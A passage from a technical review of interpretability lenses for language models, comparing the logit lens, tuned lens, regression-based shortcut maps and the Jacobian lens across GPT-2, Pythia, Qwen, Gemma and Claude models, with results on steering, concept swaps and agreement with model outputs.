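Early states probably hold little that a simple map can turn into a specific prediction, but this doesn't show that the model itself is predicting "the" at those layers. Two further tests would help show whether the frequent tokens come from the lens. The first is to apply the trained lens to a layer's average state and see whether the same tokens appear. The second is to train the lens on a different kind of text, such as computer code. If the frequent tokens changed with the corpus while the hidden states stayed the same, they would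 have come from the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that two lenses that differ only in their training corpus can show different tokens for the same hidden states.

### Word frequency in GPT-2's readouts

The plain logit lens has no trained bias term of its own, but it can inherit one from the model. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned constant vector after rescaling, and the unembedding matrix turns this vector into a fixed score for each token. The lens adds these scores to every readout at every layer.

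In a small 2026 experiment on the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between these fixed scores and the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656 over a sample of 300,000 tokens. Across 60 prompts, the token that the model finally ranked first had a median rank of 43 in the layer-0 readout with the fixed scores and 910 without them.

Most of the early predictive success suggested by a median rank of 43 in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens seems to disappear when a constant is removed. Gupta and colleagues report that in Pythia-6.9B, a third of final predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens, and roughly 60% are among the first thousand. A fixed list of tokens in order of frequency would therefore place the median prediction between rank 11 and rank 1,000, without using any information about the prompt. These figures may differ for GPT-2 and the 60 prompts, but such a list could plausibly achieve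 a median rank of 43.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the lens because the model's own output includes the fixed scores. Removing them only from the readout makes the two harder to match, even if the lens decodes the state well. A cleaner test would remove them from both, or compare the readout with the fixed scores alone. A correlation of 0.656 also leaves more than half of the variation in the fixed scores unexplained, so the constant does not simply encode frequency.

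Another result from the same experiment shows how far a score based on ranks can mislead. When the J-lens kept only the largest 1% of its matrix entries, it beat the plain logit lens on that score at 7 of 11 layers, whereas the full J-lens had lost at all 11. But the reduced J-lens produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged mainly to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. This is the most direct evidence here that outlier dimensions can make the same tokens recur, although it comes from a cut-down J-lens, not the plain logit lens.

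### Recurring tokens with a function

A recurring token may still be informative, so frequency alone is not a reason to discard it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes preliminary evidence from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose vocabulary is largely Chinese and English. Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" appear when the model reads ambiguous sentences. This readout used a J-lens, and it is unknown whether the plain logit lens would also show these tokens.

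Follow-up work on the same model identified four such tokens, including 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They appeared in readouts for English poems, jokes and crossword clues. For the line "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line," they appeared at the line break, just before "poem" and "song". They mostly disappeared when the prompt began with "A poem:", so the lens does not add them to every readout.

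The researchers then used steering to test whether the tokens matter. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. They pushed the states away from the four tokens' directions and generated 50 replies per prompt. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the unsteered model explained the pun on "beat", while the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. Steering also made the model less likely to continue a poem in rhyme or to answer a hint at wordplay with puns. Steering with random directions had little or no effect, even at the strongest push they found that left the replies coherent.

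This is good evidence that the directions are connected to how the model interprets a text, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them. When the researchers only removed each state's component along a token's direction, the replies generally stayed the same. They suspect that the J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removal leaves a remainder, which a strong push overcomes. It is also possible that a strong push disturbs some neighbouring process that the model needs for jokes and poems.

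A different token, 大概率 ("most likely"), recurred on questions with several possible answers. Asked where John went when he ran out of pencils, the model normally listed several places. When it was steered away from the token, its answer was that he went to the stationery store. On five such prompts, the unsteered model gave a single answer less than 12% of the time, and steering raised this rate considerably.

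The token "gcd" appeared on every question about least common multiples that the researchers tried. One way to find a least common multiple is to multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, so the token suggests a particular method. The researchers averaged the hidden states for problems with each divisor, then used the averages to replace a divisor of 9 with a divisor of 3. For 27 and 90, the model's answer changed from 270 to 810, which is their product, 2,430, divided by 3 instead of 9. The researchers used averages because steering along the token's own direction had no such effect. The recurring token named a quantity that the model used, but the model did not use it through the token's direction.

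Such tokens seem to be rare. The researchers searched for more in several thousand texts, including encyclopaedia articles, legal cases and programming sessions, and recorded every token that ranked in the top 20 at some middle or late layer. Most of the tokens that recurred often were predictable from the surface of the text. Only a handful of the others held up, and the researchers have not yet tested most of those by steering. They suspect that the vocabulary limits what a lens can show, because a computation is visible only if a single token names it.

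## Maps trained to match the output

The logit lens replaces all of a model's remaining updates with zero. Researchers have also tried replacing them with the model's own last layer, a learned constant, or a learned matrix and constant. Training fits the constant and the matrix only to the model's output, so they can improve agreement with that output without describing the intermediate steps more accurately.

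### Keeping the last layer

The variant that nostalgebraist devised for GPT-Neo skips all the remaining layers except the last one, L:

extended logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)))

This takes no training. It should help most when the last layer does much of the moving of concepts into the directions that W_U reads, as the sharp change of covariance at the end of Pythia 12B suggests. But the last layer was trained only on states from the layer just below it, so it may handle a state from layer 10 no better than the output layer does. Belrose and colleagues call the variant only partially successful on GPT-Neo, where its marginal bias remained large.

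Researchers can combine this variant with a learned correction. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens both with and without the last layer.

### Adding a constant

A learned constant gives each layer its own fixed vector, b_ℓ, with as many numbers as the hidden state:

debiased logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

This addresses the missing offset, but not directions that change meaning between layers.

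One could also compute such a constant without training, by averaging the updates from later layers over many texts. Belrose and colleagues instead learn it from the model's output, so their constant can reflect general word frequencies as well as the offset.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens multiplies the state by a learned matrix, A_ℓ, before it adds the constant:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

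The matrix accounts for the changed directions. Because the normalisation comes afterwards, the matrix can also shrink an outlier dimension that would otherwise inflate the vector's length. Belrose and colleagues call the pair A_ℓ and b_ℓ a translator and train one for each layer.

The translators reuse the model's own W_U, which keeps them small. For GPT-2 XL, each translator matrix has 2.56 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new output matrices took longer to train and often gave worse predictions. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar difference in GPT-J-6B, on texts where the model predicted the next token correctly. At the best layer, linear maps that reuse the model's output layer predicted that token 98.0% of the time, compared with 85.7% for maps that go straight to the vocabulary.

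Each layer has a single affine map, which is the same for every text and takes only one position as input. It can at best estimate the information that attention will bring in later, and it cannot reproduce non-linear steps. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head whose output points toward the answer only after a later multilayer perceptron has transformed it. Such a head scores low with either lens.

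### Training and results

The KL loss described earlier compares the readout with the model's output, not with the text's actual next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning anything the model hasn't learned.

Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity, so training begins from the plain logit lens. They train for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. They prefer to use held-out text from the same source as the model's training data. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

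Evaluated on 16.4 million tokens per model, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between models. Perplexity measures how well a readout predicts the text's actual next token, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens also had a much lower marginal bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

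Some of the gain in perplexity may come from better calibration alone. A plain readout can rank the right token first but give it far too little probability, and an affine map can correct this without changing the tokens' ranking. But *Darkness Visible* also finds higher top-1 accuracy with the tuned lens, which shows that the ranking improves too.

A translator trained on one layer mostly works on neighbouring layers, as in Pythia 12B. Outlier dimensions make transfer worse from a layer that has them to one that doesn't than in the opposite direction, possibly because the translator has learned to cancel values that the new layer lacks.

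Translators can also work on fine-tuned versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, keeping Vicuna's own output layer. On conversations, they found no significant difference between this transferred lens and one trained on Vicuna. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence was up to 0.3 bits per byte higher. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses. However, at around four bytes per token, a difference of 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which is not negligible.

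Another of their experiments tests the lens on something it was not trained to predict. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and the point in training at which its final answer stopped changing. Questions that the model learned late should also need more layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two measures was positive on all 11 tasks and higher than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On a task that asks whether two questions are paraphrases, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The layers at which tuned-lens readouts settle therefore seem to be informative, at least for such tasks.

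Gupta and colleagues provide a second check. In their multiple-choice experiments, they used the tuned lens to find the first layer where the top-ranked tokens were all valid options. On average, this layer matched the one found by a test without a lens, which was the layer where copying a state from another task began to change the type of answer.

### The test of causal fidelity

A trained map can predict a model's output from features that the model doesn't use. To test whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the lens's predictions and removed them from the model's hidden states.

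They define the influence of a direction v on a function f, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, as

influence(v; f) = E[ KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v removed) ) ]

The researchers searched for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the next most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average over many texts. Setting it to zero would also delete any constant that the lens relies on, which would make the direction seem more important than it is.

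At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Directions with little influence on the lens did affect the model to some extent, since removing even the least influential ones changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second test measures whether the lens and the model respond similarly to the same change in the hidden state. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions at each layer with the components from another text. They compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's token probabilities, giving rare tokens little weight. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens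 than for the logit lens.

These results are good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on features irrelevant to the model, although both models are small. But neither test can detect answer skipping. Suppose the lens turns a state that holds "Mars" into "red". Removing the Mars direction makes "red" less likely both in the readout and in the model's output, because the later layers need Mars to arrive at "red". The lens passes both tests even though the state never held "red". Causal fidelity in this sense means that the lens predicts the output from the features the model uses, but the lens can still be wrong about when the model combines them.

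### Linear shortcuts

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a similar correction that needs much less computing. They fit the matrix by ordinary linear regression, choosing A to minimise the squared distance between the mapped state and the true final state:

A = argmin Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_final‖²

The sum runs over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. The map has no constant term, but if all the states at a layer share a large average μ, then Aμ is the same for every text and acts as a constant.

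With the map, top-1 agreement on the largest GPT-2 was 28 to 45% in the early layers. Until layer 44 of 48, it was more than 20 percentage points higher than without the map. The improvement was even clearer on BERT, a model that fills in masked words, where the unmapped states gave almost no correct predictions in the first ten layers. Yom Din and colleagues also checked BERT's readouts by hand for 50 sentences. They judged that 85.4% of the top-five tokens from mapped states fit the sentence grammatically, compared with 52.8% from unmapped states.

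Swapping maps trained on Wikipedia with maps trained on news articles reduced precision by 5.5% and 8% for the 24-layer GPT-2 and hardly changed it for BERT, so the maps seem to learn mostly general features of the model.

Squared error penalizes errors in every direction in which the final state varies, including directions that hardly affect the token scores, while KL divergence penalizes only errors that change the output. Both research groups left a direct comparison of the two losses to future work.

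These shortcuts are mainly meant for early exit, which saves computing time by stopping the model once the confidence of an intermediate prediction is high enough. Skipping ahead to the answer is no disadvantage here, since the user wants the answer as early as possible. When Yom Din and colleagues aimed for 95% agreement on the 24-layer GPT-2, early exit saved an average of 3.3 layers with their map and 1.4 without it.

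Later work has tried to make the maps smaller. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces the full matrix with two narrow ones, which form a bottleneck 1% as wide as the hidden state. *One Jump Is All You Need* (Seshadri, 2025) reuses one such map at every layer of GPT2-XL, Phi3-Mini and Llama2-7B. Before applying the map, the method shifts each dimension by its average and rescales it by its spread, which should remove shared offsets and reduce the influence of outlier dimensions.

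The single map did nearly as well as a separate map for each layer, and better than one trained on all layers together. This fits Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the trained corrections barely change in the middle of the network. But none of these narrow maps exceeded 60% top-1 agreement at any layer, and in late layers they did no better than the unmodified states. The bottleneck may explain the late-layer result, because a state near the end needs little correction and loses information when it passes through 16 numbers instead of 1,600.

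A full matrix can do much better on a narrow task. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) replaced the last five layers of a 26-layer model with one affine map, and the model scored 0.618 instead of 0.619 on 3,000 test examples. The result does not extend to ordinary text, where the same map would have to cover many more kinds of prediction. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that recent models spread their processing more evenly across layers, which may make their intermediate predictions less reliable.

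Other successors change the training target. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) runs the model's remaining layers on just two tokens and trains a linear map to reproduce the result. The target therefore leaves out most of the information later layers would take from the rest of the prompt. But those layers can still turn "Mars" into "red", so leaving out that information should not prevent the readout from skipping "Mars".

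Pal and colleagues trained their maps to predict later tokens as well as the next one. For example, from a state where GPT-J was about to write "New", the map was trained to predict "York". The map from the best layer predicted the token after next with 29.2% accuracy, and a learned prompt that passes the state through the model's remaining layers achieved 48.4%. Hidden states therefore contain information about later words that a linear map only partly recovers, and the tuned lens is not trained to show it.

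### What the constant contributes in early layers

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of the lens's correction comes from the constant it adds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input in these layers.

A constant cannot carry information about the prompt, because it is the same for every prompt. If s is the factor by which the normalisation divides, and we leave out its learned parameters, the scores are

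W_U (h + b) / s = W_U h / s + W_U b / s

The second term favours the same tokens for every prompt, and only its size varies. All other differences between prompts come from h, which the lens projects onto the same directions as the plain logit lens does.

A constant can nevertheless improve the usual measures a great deal. Take a readout q that is identical on every prompt, and write p_x for the model's output on text x and p̄ for its average output. The expected error then splits exactly into two parts:

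E_x[ KL(p_x ‖ q) ] = E_x[ KL(p_x ‖ p̄) ] + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The last term is the marginal bias, and the best constant readout, q = p̄, reduces it to zero. The other term measures how much the model's outputs differ between prompts, and no constant readout can reduce it. Suppose the model is certain of "Mars" on half of all prompts and of "red" on the other half. A readout that always gives each of these two words a probability of 1/32 has an error of 5 bits. Raising both probabilities to 1/2 reduces the error to 1 bit, although the readout still gives the same output for both kinds of prompt.

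The evidence doesn't establish that the lens ignores its input, though. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the offset (3, 3) added no information about the prompt, but it revealed a difference between "Mars" and "red" that was already in the states. A near-identity matrix with a constant could do the same in Sonnet 4.5. Such a lens would ignore the prompt in practice only if the constant were large enough to outweigh the state's contribution. One test is to compare the lens's error with E_x[KL(p_x ‖ p̄)], the lowest error any fixed readout can reach. A lower error would show that the lens uses the state.

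The finding may not hold for other models either. In GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues reached at least 28% agreement in early layers using a matrix without a separate constant. A readout that always had the same top token would agree far less often. Regression has no starting point to stay close to, unlike the tuned lens's training. Fitting a regression map to Sonnet 4.5's early layers would therefore show whether the model or the training explains the difference.

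### The tuned lens in other studies

The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but it is not always more useful. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to tell whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct, using features of its readouts such as the rank of the output token at each layer. On three Llama models, the classifiers were 77.6 to 78.2% accurate with the logit lens and 77.5 to 77.9% accurate with the tuned lens. A bias that is the same for every question would do little harm here, because a classifier can adjust for it.

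When *Surrogate Fidelity* replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses, its results did not change materially either, but this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens at choosing where to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to pick one of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and compared the picks with the best layer found by exhaustive search. The logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five groups of prompts, but the tuned lens did so for only one. According to the study, this is because steering adds a direction that the model's own output layer reads without any learned correction.

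*LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the positions where a language model processes parts of an image. These lenses improved results over the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one combination of language model and image encoder, but made them worse for the other three. One possible reason is that such models usually don't learn to predict anything useful at image positions, so their output there is a poor target. The training set was also small, at about 1.15 million image tokens.

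### Effects on the three faults

Of the three lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared on Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens matched the model's output best at every depth, with the lowest KL divergence and the highest top-1 agreement. It is trained to match that output, and much of its advantage in early layers may come from word frequencies.

The tuned lens makes the problem of early answers worse, because it is trained to predict the model's output regardless of what the intermediate state represents. Barez and colleagues describe it as a tool for finding what the model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing. It is therefore not an improvement on the logit lens for finding intermediate concepts.

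Even so, the tuned lens does not always predict the model's output. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment, in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the readouts' accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. A lens that always showed the eventual output would have been at chance at every layer. The training text presumably contains few prompts of this kind, so the translators were trained on few examples of how the later layers change the answer.

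Training a map to match the model's output sharply reduces marginal bias, but the same tokens may still recur at the top of readouts for unrelated prompts. In early layers, the map's trained constant can replace the logit lens's odd fragments with "the" and the comma, which are no more informative about the prompt.

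## Maps built from causal effects

Training a map to match the model's output rewards it for using any correlation that helps predict that output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is instead built by measuring how the model's later layers turn a small change in an intermediate state into a change in the final states. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it as a refinement of the logit lens and produced most of the evidence for it.

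### How the Jacobian lens works

If one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t increases slightly, the remaining layers carry the change to the final state at position t and, through attention, to the final state at every later position t′. For a small enough change, the shift in each final state is proportional to the change. The Jacobian matrix lists how much each number in a final state shifts per unit change in each number in the intermediate state.

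This matrix differs from text to text and from one pair of positions to the next. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all pairs in which t′ is the same as t or later, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ]

A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, and in only 128 of them are the two positions the same. The result is one matrix per layer, which the lens applies before the usual final steps:

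J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In these terms, the logit lens assumes that a small change at layer ℓ reaches the end of the network unaltered and affects only the position where it occurs.

The method needs no training, but it does need one backward pass through the model for each number in the hidden state, which means 1,600 passes per batch of text for GPT-2 XL. *The Jacobian lens* (2026), an interactive web page, reports that the computation took about 11 hours on a laptop for 23 layers of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 100 texts. Fewer texts may be enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens averaged over ten texts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more texts improved it modestly.

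The matrix also gives each token a direction in the hidden state, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of W_U J_ℓ. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small step along this vector raises the token's score more, on average over contexts, than an equally small step in any other direction. (This treats the score as linear in the final state, ignoring the division by that state's length.) Researchers can therefore use the vectors to change a hidden state as well as to read it.

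### What the averaging removes

Suppose that we strengthen the "Mars" direction slightly in three texts and record how four output scores change. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Mars | red | two | rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the planet's colour | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for its number of moons | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reports on a space mission | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

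In each text, the strongest effect is on the word that best fits that text. Only the effect on "Mars" is common to all three, so "Mars" ranks first in the average. A Jacobian computed from the first text alone would have ranked "red" first.

Ostrow and colleagues make this exact. For a direction v of length one, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

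The first factor is the average size of the effect. The second measures how well the effects at different later positions agree, and the third measures how well the effects in different texts agree. The second and third factors run from 0 to 1. If the four scores in the table were the numbers of the final state, the Mars direction would have a ρ_c of 0.73. A direction with equally large but mutually perpendicular effects in 1,000 texts would have a ρ_c of only about 0.03, so it would almost disappear from the lens.

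Because the J-lens uses an average Jacobian, it is a poor guide to what the later layers will do with one particular state. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they illustrate the difference on four open models.

Averaging does not rule out answer skipping either. The J-lens is a linear map, so like the tuned lens it adds up the contributions of different parts of a state. If the state also holds the information that a colour word comes next, and this adds 2 each to "red" and "blue", then "red" has 3 and overtakes "Mars". Averaging also preserves associations that hold in most texts. On the actual Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "Mars" before "red", but this is only one prompt, and the method does not guarantee that order.

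Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens also has no constant that can correct for an offset. In the two-dimensional example, the later layers subtract (3, 3) from every state. A small change to the state doesn't change the amount subtracted, so the Jacobian is the identity, and the J-lens would still put "the" first. It would correct the swapped axes, though, if the later layers swap them back in the same way for every text. The average state at a layer, μ, contributes J_ℓ μ to every readout there, which could make some tokens recur.

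### Recovering known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry, and typing errors. For each prompt, they knew which intermediate concept the model should work out, and each concept was a single token. They read one chosen position per prompt and calculated pass@k for a range of k. Each lens's score was the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first at some layer scores 1.

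The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the multi-hop questions and associations and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. At the positions chosen for those two sets, the next token was a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token has little chance of showing anything else.

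For multi-hop questions, the plain logit lens is nearly as good by this measure. But the measure counts a concept at whatever depth it appears, so a lens that shows "Mars" at 40% of the network's depth scores the same as one that shows it at 70%. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, gives this as a reason the scores may understate the J-lens's practical advantage. Intermediate concepts probably stay in the state until late layers, where the logit lens works better.

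Comparisons between the lenses support this. In Sonnet 4.5, the cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely agree in these layers, which are also where the J-lens most often shows concepts the logit lens misses. Between layers 62 and 92, the logit lens's readouts gradually approach the J-lens's.

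The scores also don't measure order. A lens that showed "red" at layer 40 and "Mars" at layer 60 would get full credit, although a researcher would call that skipping. The evidence on order comes mainly from single cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The values 21, 42 and 49 at first rose together through the J-lens's list, then separated at around layer 71. The value 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching found the same order.

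It is less clear which part of the method makes it better than the logit lens. Nanda argues that the gain comes from including effects on later positions. A model reading the name "Michael Jordan" looks up "basketball" long before it is likely to write the word, and effects on later positions reveal this. He notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, J-lens variants restricted to the same position beat the logit lens only slightly.

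Yan and colleagues provide a partial check on Qwen3-8B, with the same six kinds of task and a J-lens fitted on 200 texts. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens. They also refitted the lens using only some pairs of positions:

| Pairs used for the average | Multi-hop | Order of operations | Mean of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
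| All | 16.6 | 12.8 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 16.4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 1% | 13.3 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 13.3 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.8 | 6.2 | 15.0 |

On multi-hop questions, using only the later positions works as well as the full lens, which fits Nanda's explanation. On the other five tasks, using only the same position works better than using only the later ones, so the explanation seems to hold for some kinds of concept more than others. Yan and colleagues did not run the logit lens on these prompts, so the table doesn't show whether the same-position version improves on the logit lens.

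Keeping only the strongest 20% of position pairs may be an easy improvement. It raised the mean count by 18% (second row), though it did not help on multi-hop questions. A pair's strength is the squared size of the Jacobian between its two positions. A small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total, and Yan and colleagues regard the rest as noise. They describe the work as unfinished.

### Removing and swapping concepts

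Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction each lens assigns to a concept. They removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept from the model's states and measured how much the output changed. On the multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens vector caused about twice as much KL divergence as removing either the logit-lens or the tuned-lens vector.

Part of this difference is expected because J-lens vectors are, by construction, the directions with the largest average effect on a token's score. However, the vector for "Mars" is built from effects on the score of "Mars", while the test measures the effect on an output such as "red". Removing the J-lens vector of an unrelated token as a control would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

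The swap test is more demanding because the output has to change to one particular word. It expresses a state in terms of two J-lens vectors, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything else in the state alone. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" afterwards. In matrix form, with the two vectors as the columns of V and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse,

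c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 before the swap and 6 after it. Across 50 two-hop prompts, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' vectors succeeded less often on all three models.

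In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the same swap worked across different questions about a country, month, animal or number. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. For numbers, either the model computes without these directions or the J-lens has the wrong ones.

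In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each intermediate concept without using a lens. They averaged the states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the J-lens part fixed in later layers. This is good evidence that the J-lens locates the part of a concept's representation that the answer depends on, at least in Anthropic's models.

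### Next-token agreement and the test on GPT-2

On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's own next token. Its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because the lens is not meant to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but a lens that produced only noise would also match the output poorly, so low agreement is not evidence for or against the J-lens.

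This matters for the most negative independent result, which comes from the small GPT-2 experiment that exposed the model's fixed frequency scores. The experiment mainly compared the J-lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's own next token over 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, even with the frequency scores removed from both. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining one the ranks were 220 and 221. In early layers, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

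The implementation looks sound. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its Jacobians matched a direct measurement of small changes almost perfectly. The small sample is also an unlikely explanation. The first fit used 30 sequences, but a second with 150 gave nearly the same ranks, and ten were enough for Sonnet 4.5. The weakness is in the test, which measures next-token recovery, where Gurnee and colleagues also report a loss, and includes no prompts with known intermediate concepts. The plain lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

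The experiment also scored both lenses at layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the tokens one to five places ahead, a measure closer to what the J-lens is for. The J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which corresponds to giving those tokens a probability thousands of times lower. This result is hard to reconcile with the J-lens being built largely from effects on later positions.

This result is not conclusive, because most upcoming tokens are common words such as "the", which a lens that shows topics would miss. A score in nats also penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the final normalisation can make a readout look confident without good reason. Comparing the ranks of upcoming nouns and names would be a fairer test. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 nats at the nearest position and about 7.2 from the third onward. It was smaller than on GPT-2 small at every distance, so these two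 models give no evidence that the J-lens does relatively worse as models grow.

### Tests on Qwen and Gemma

Results on larger open models are more favourable to the J-lens. The public code repository *JLence* reimplements the method for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B and Gemma-2-2B and 9B, with numerical checks like those in the GPT-2 experiment. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in next-token agreement through the middle layers. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, however, the J-lens's top-ranked token matched the model's in 10.7% of cases, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. On Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens agreed with the model in 11 to 14% of cases between layers 19 and 26, compared with 6 to 8% for the logit lens, but the logit lens agreed more often in later layers.

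This contradicts the ranking on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens came last. The logit lens is close to useless in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, so the J-lens can easily outperform it there. The two comparisons also differ in model size, choice of texts and recipe, and *JLence* used small samples for speed. Still, the Sonnet 4.5 result is not enough to conclude that the J-lens always agrees less with the output.

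*JLence* also includes a two-hop example about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" close to the top from layer 7 to layer 13. The logit lens produced nothing useful until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" at the top by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" just below it.

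The early "Paris" is ambiguous for a researcher looking for intermediate steps, although it counts as a success for the J-lens in the repository. "Paris" is the answer, and in Gemma it ranked above the intermediate concept, France. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model could have associated the two without using France as an intermediate step. Alternatively, the model could have used France and the lens missed it. The Leaning Tower of Pisa would make a better test because it isn't in Rome, Italy's capital.

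Swaps worked on these models too. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the models' answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The repository also includes a test that applies the same swap to questions about Germany, whose answers should stay the same. They did on Qwen2.5-7B, but on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the answer changed from "Berlin", with a probability of 0.58, to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. The "France" vector in that model seems to represent something closer to "European country". A swap test that checks only for the new answer, like the one on 50 prompts, cannot detect this.

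Gurnee and colleagues reported that removing the strongest J-lens directions impairs reasoning in particular, but one attempt to replicate this failed. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, removing the 40 strongest directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, and removing 40 random directions reduced it by 31.8%. This test removed the same 40 directions from every state, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose them afresh for each state. Another attempt in *JLence* did choose them afresh, on the two Qwen models, and did not find the effect either.

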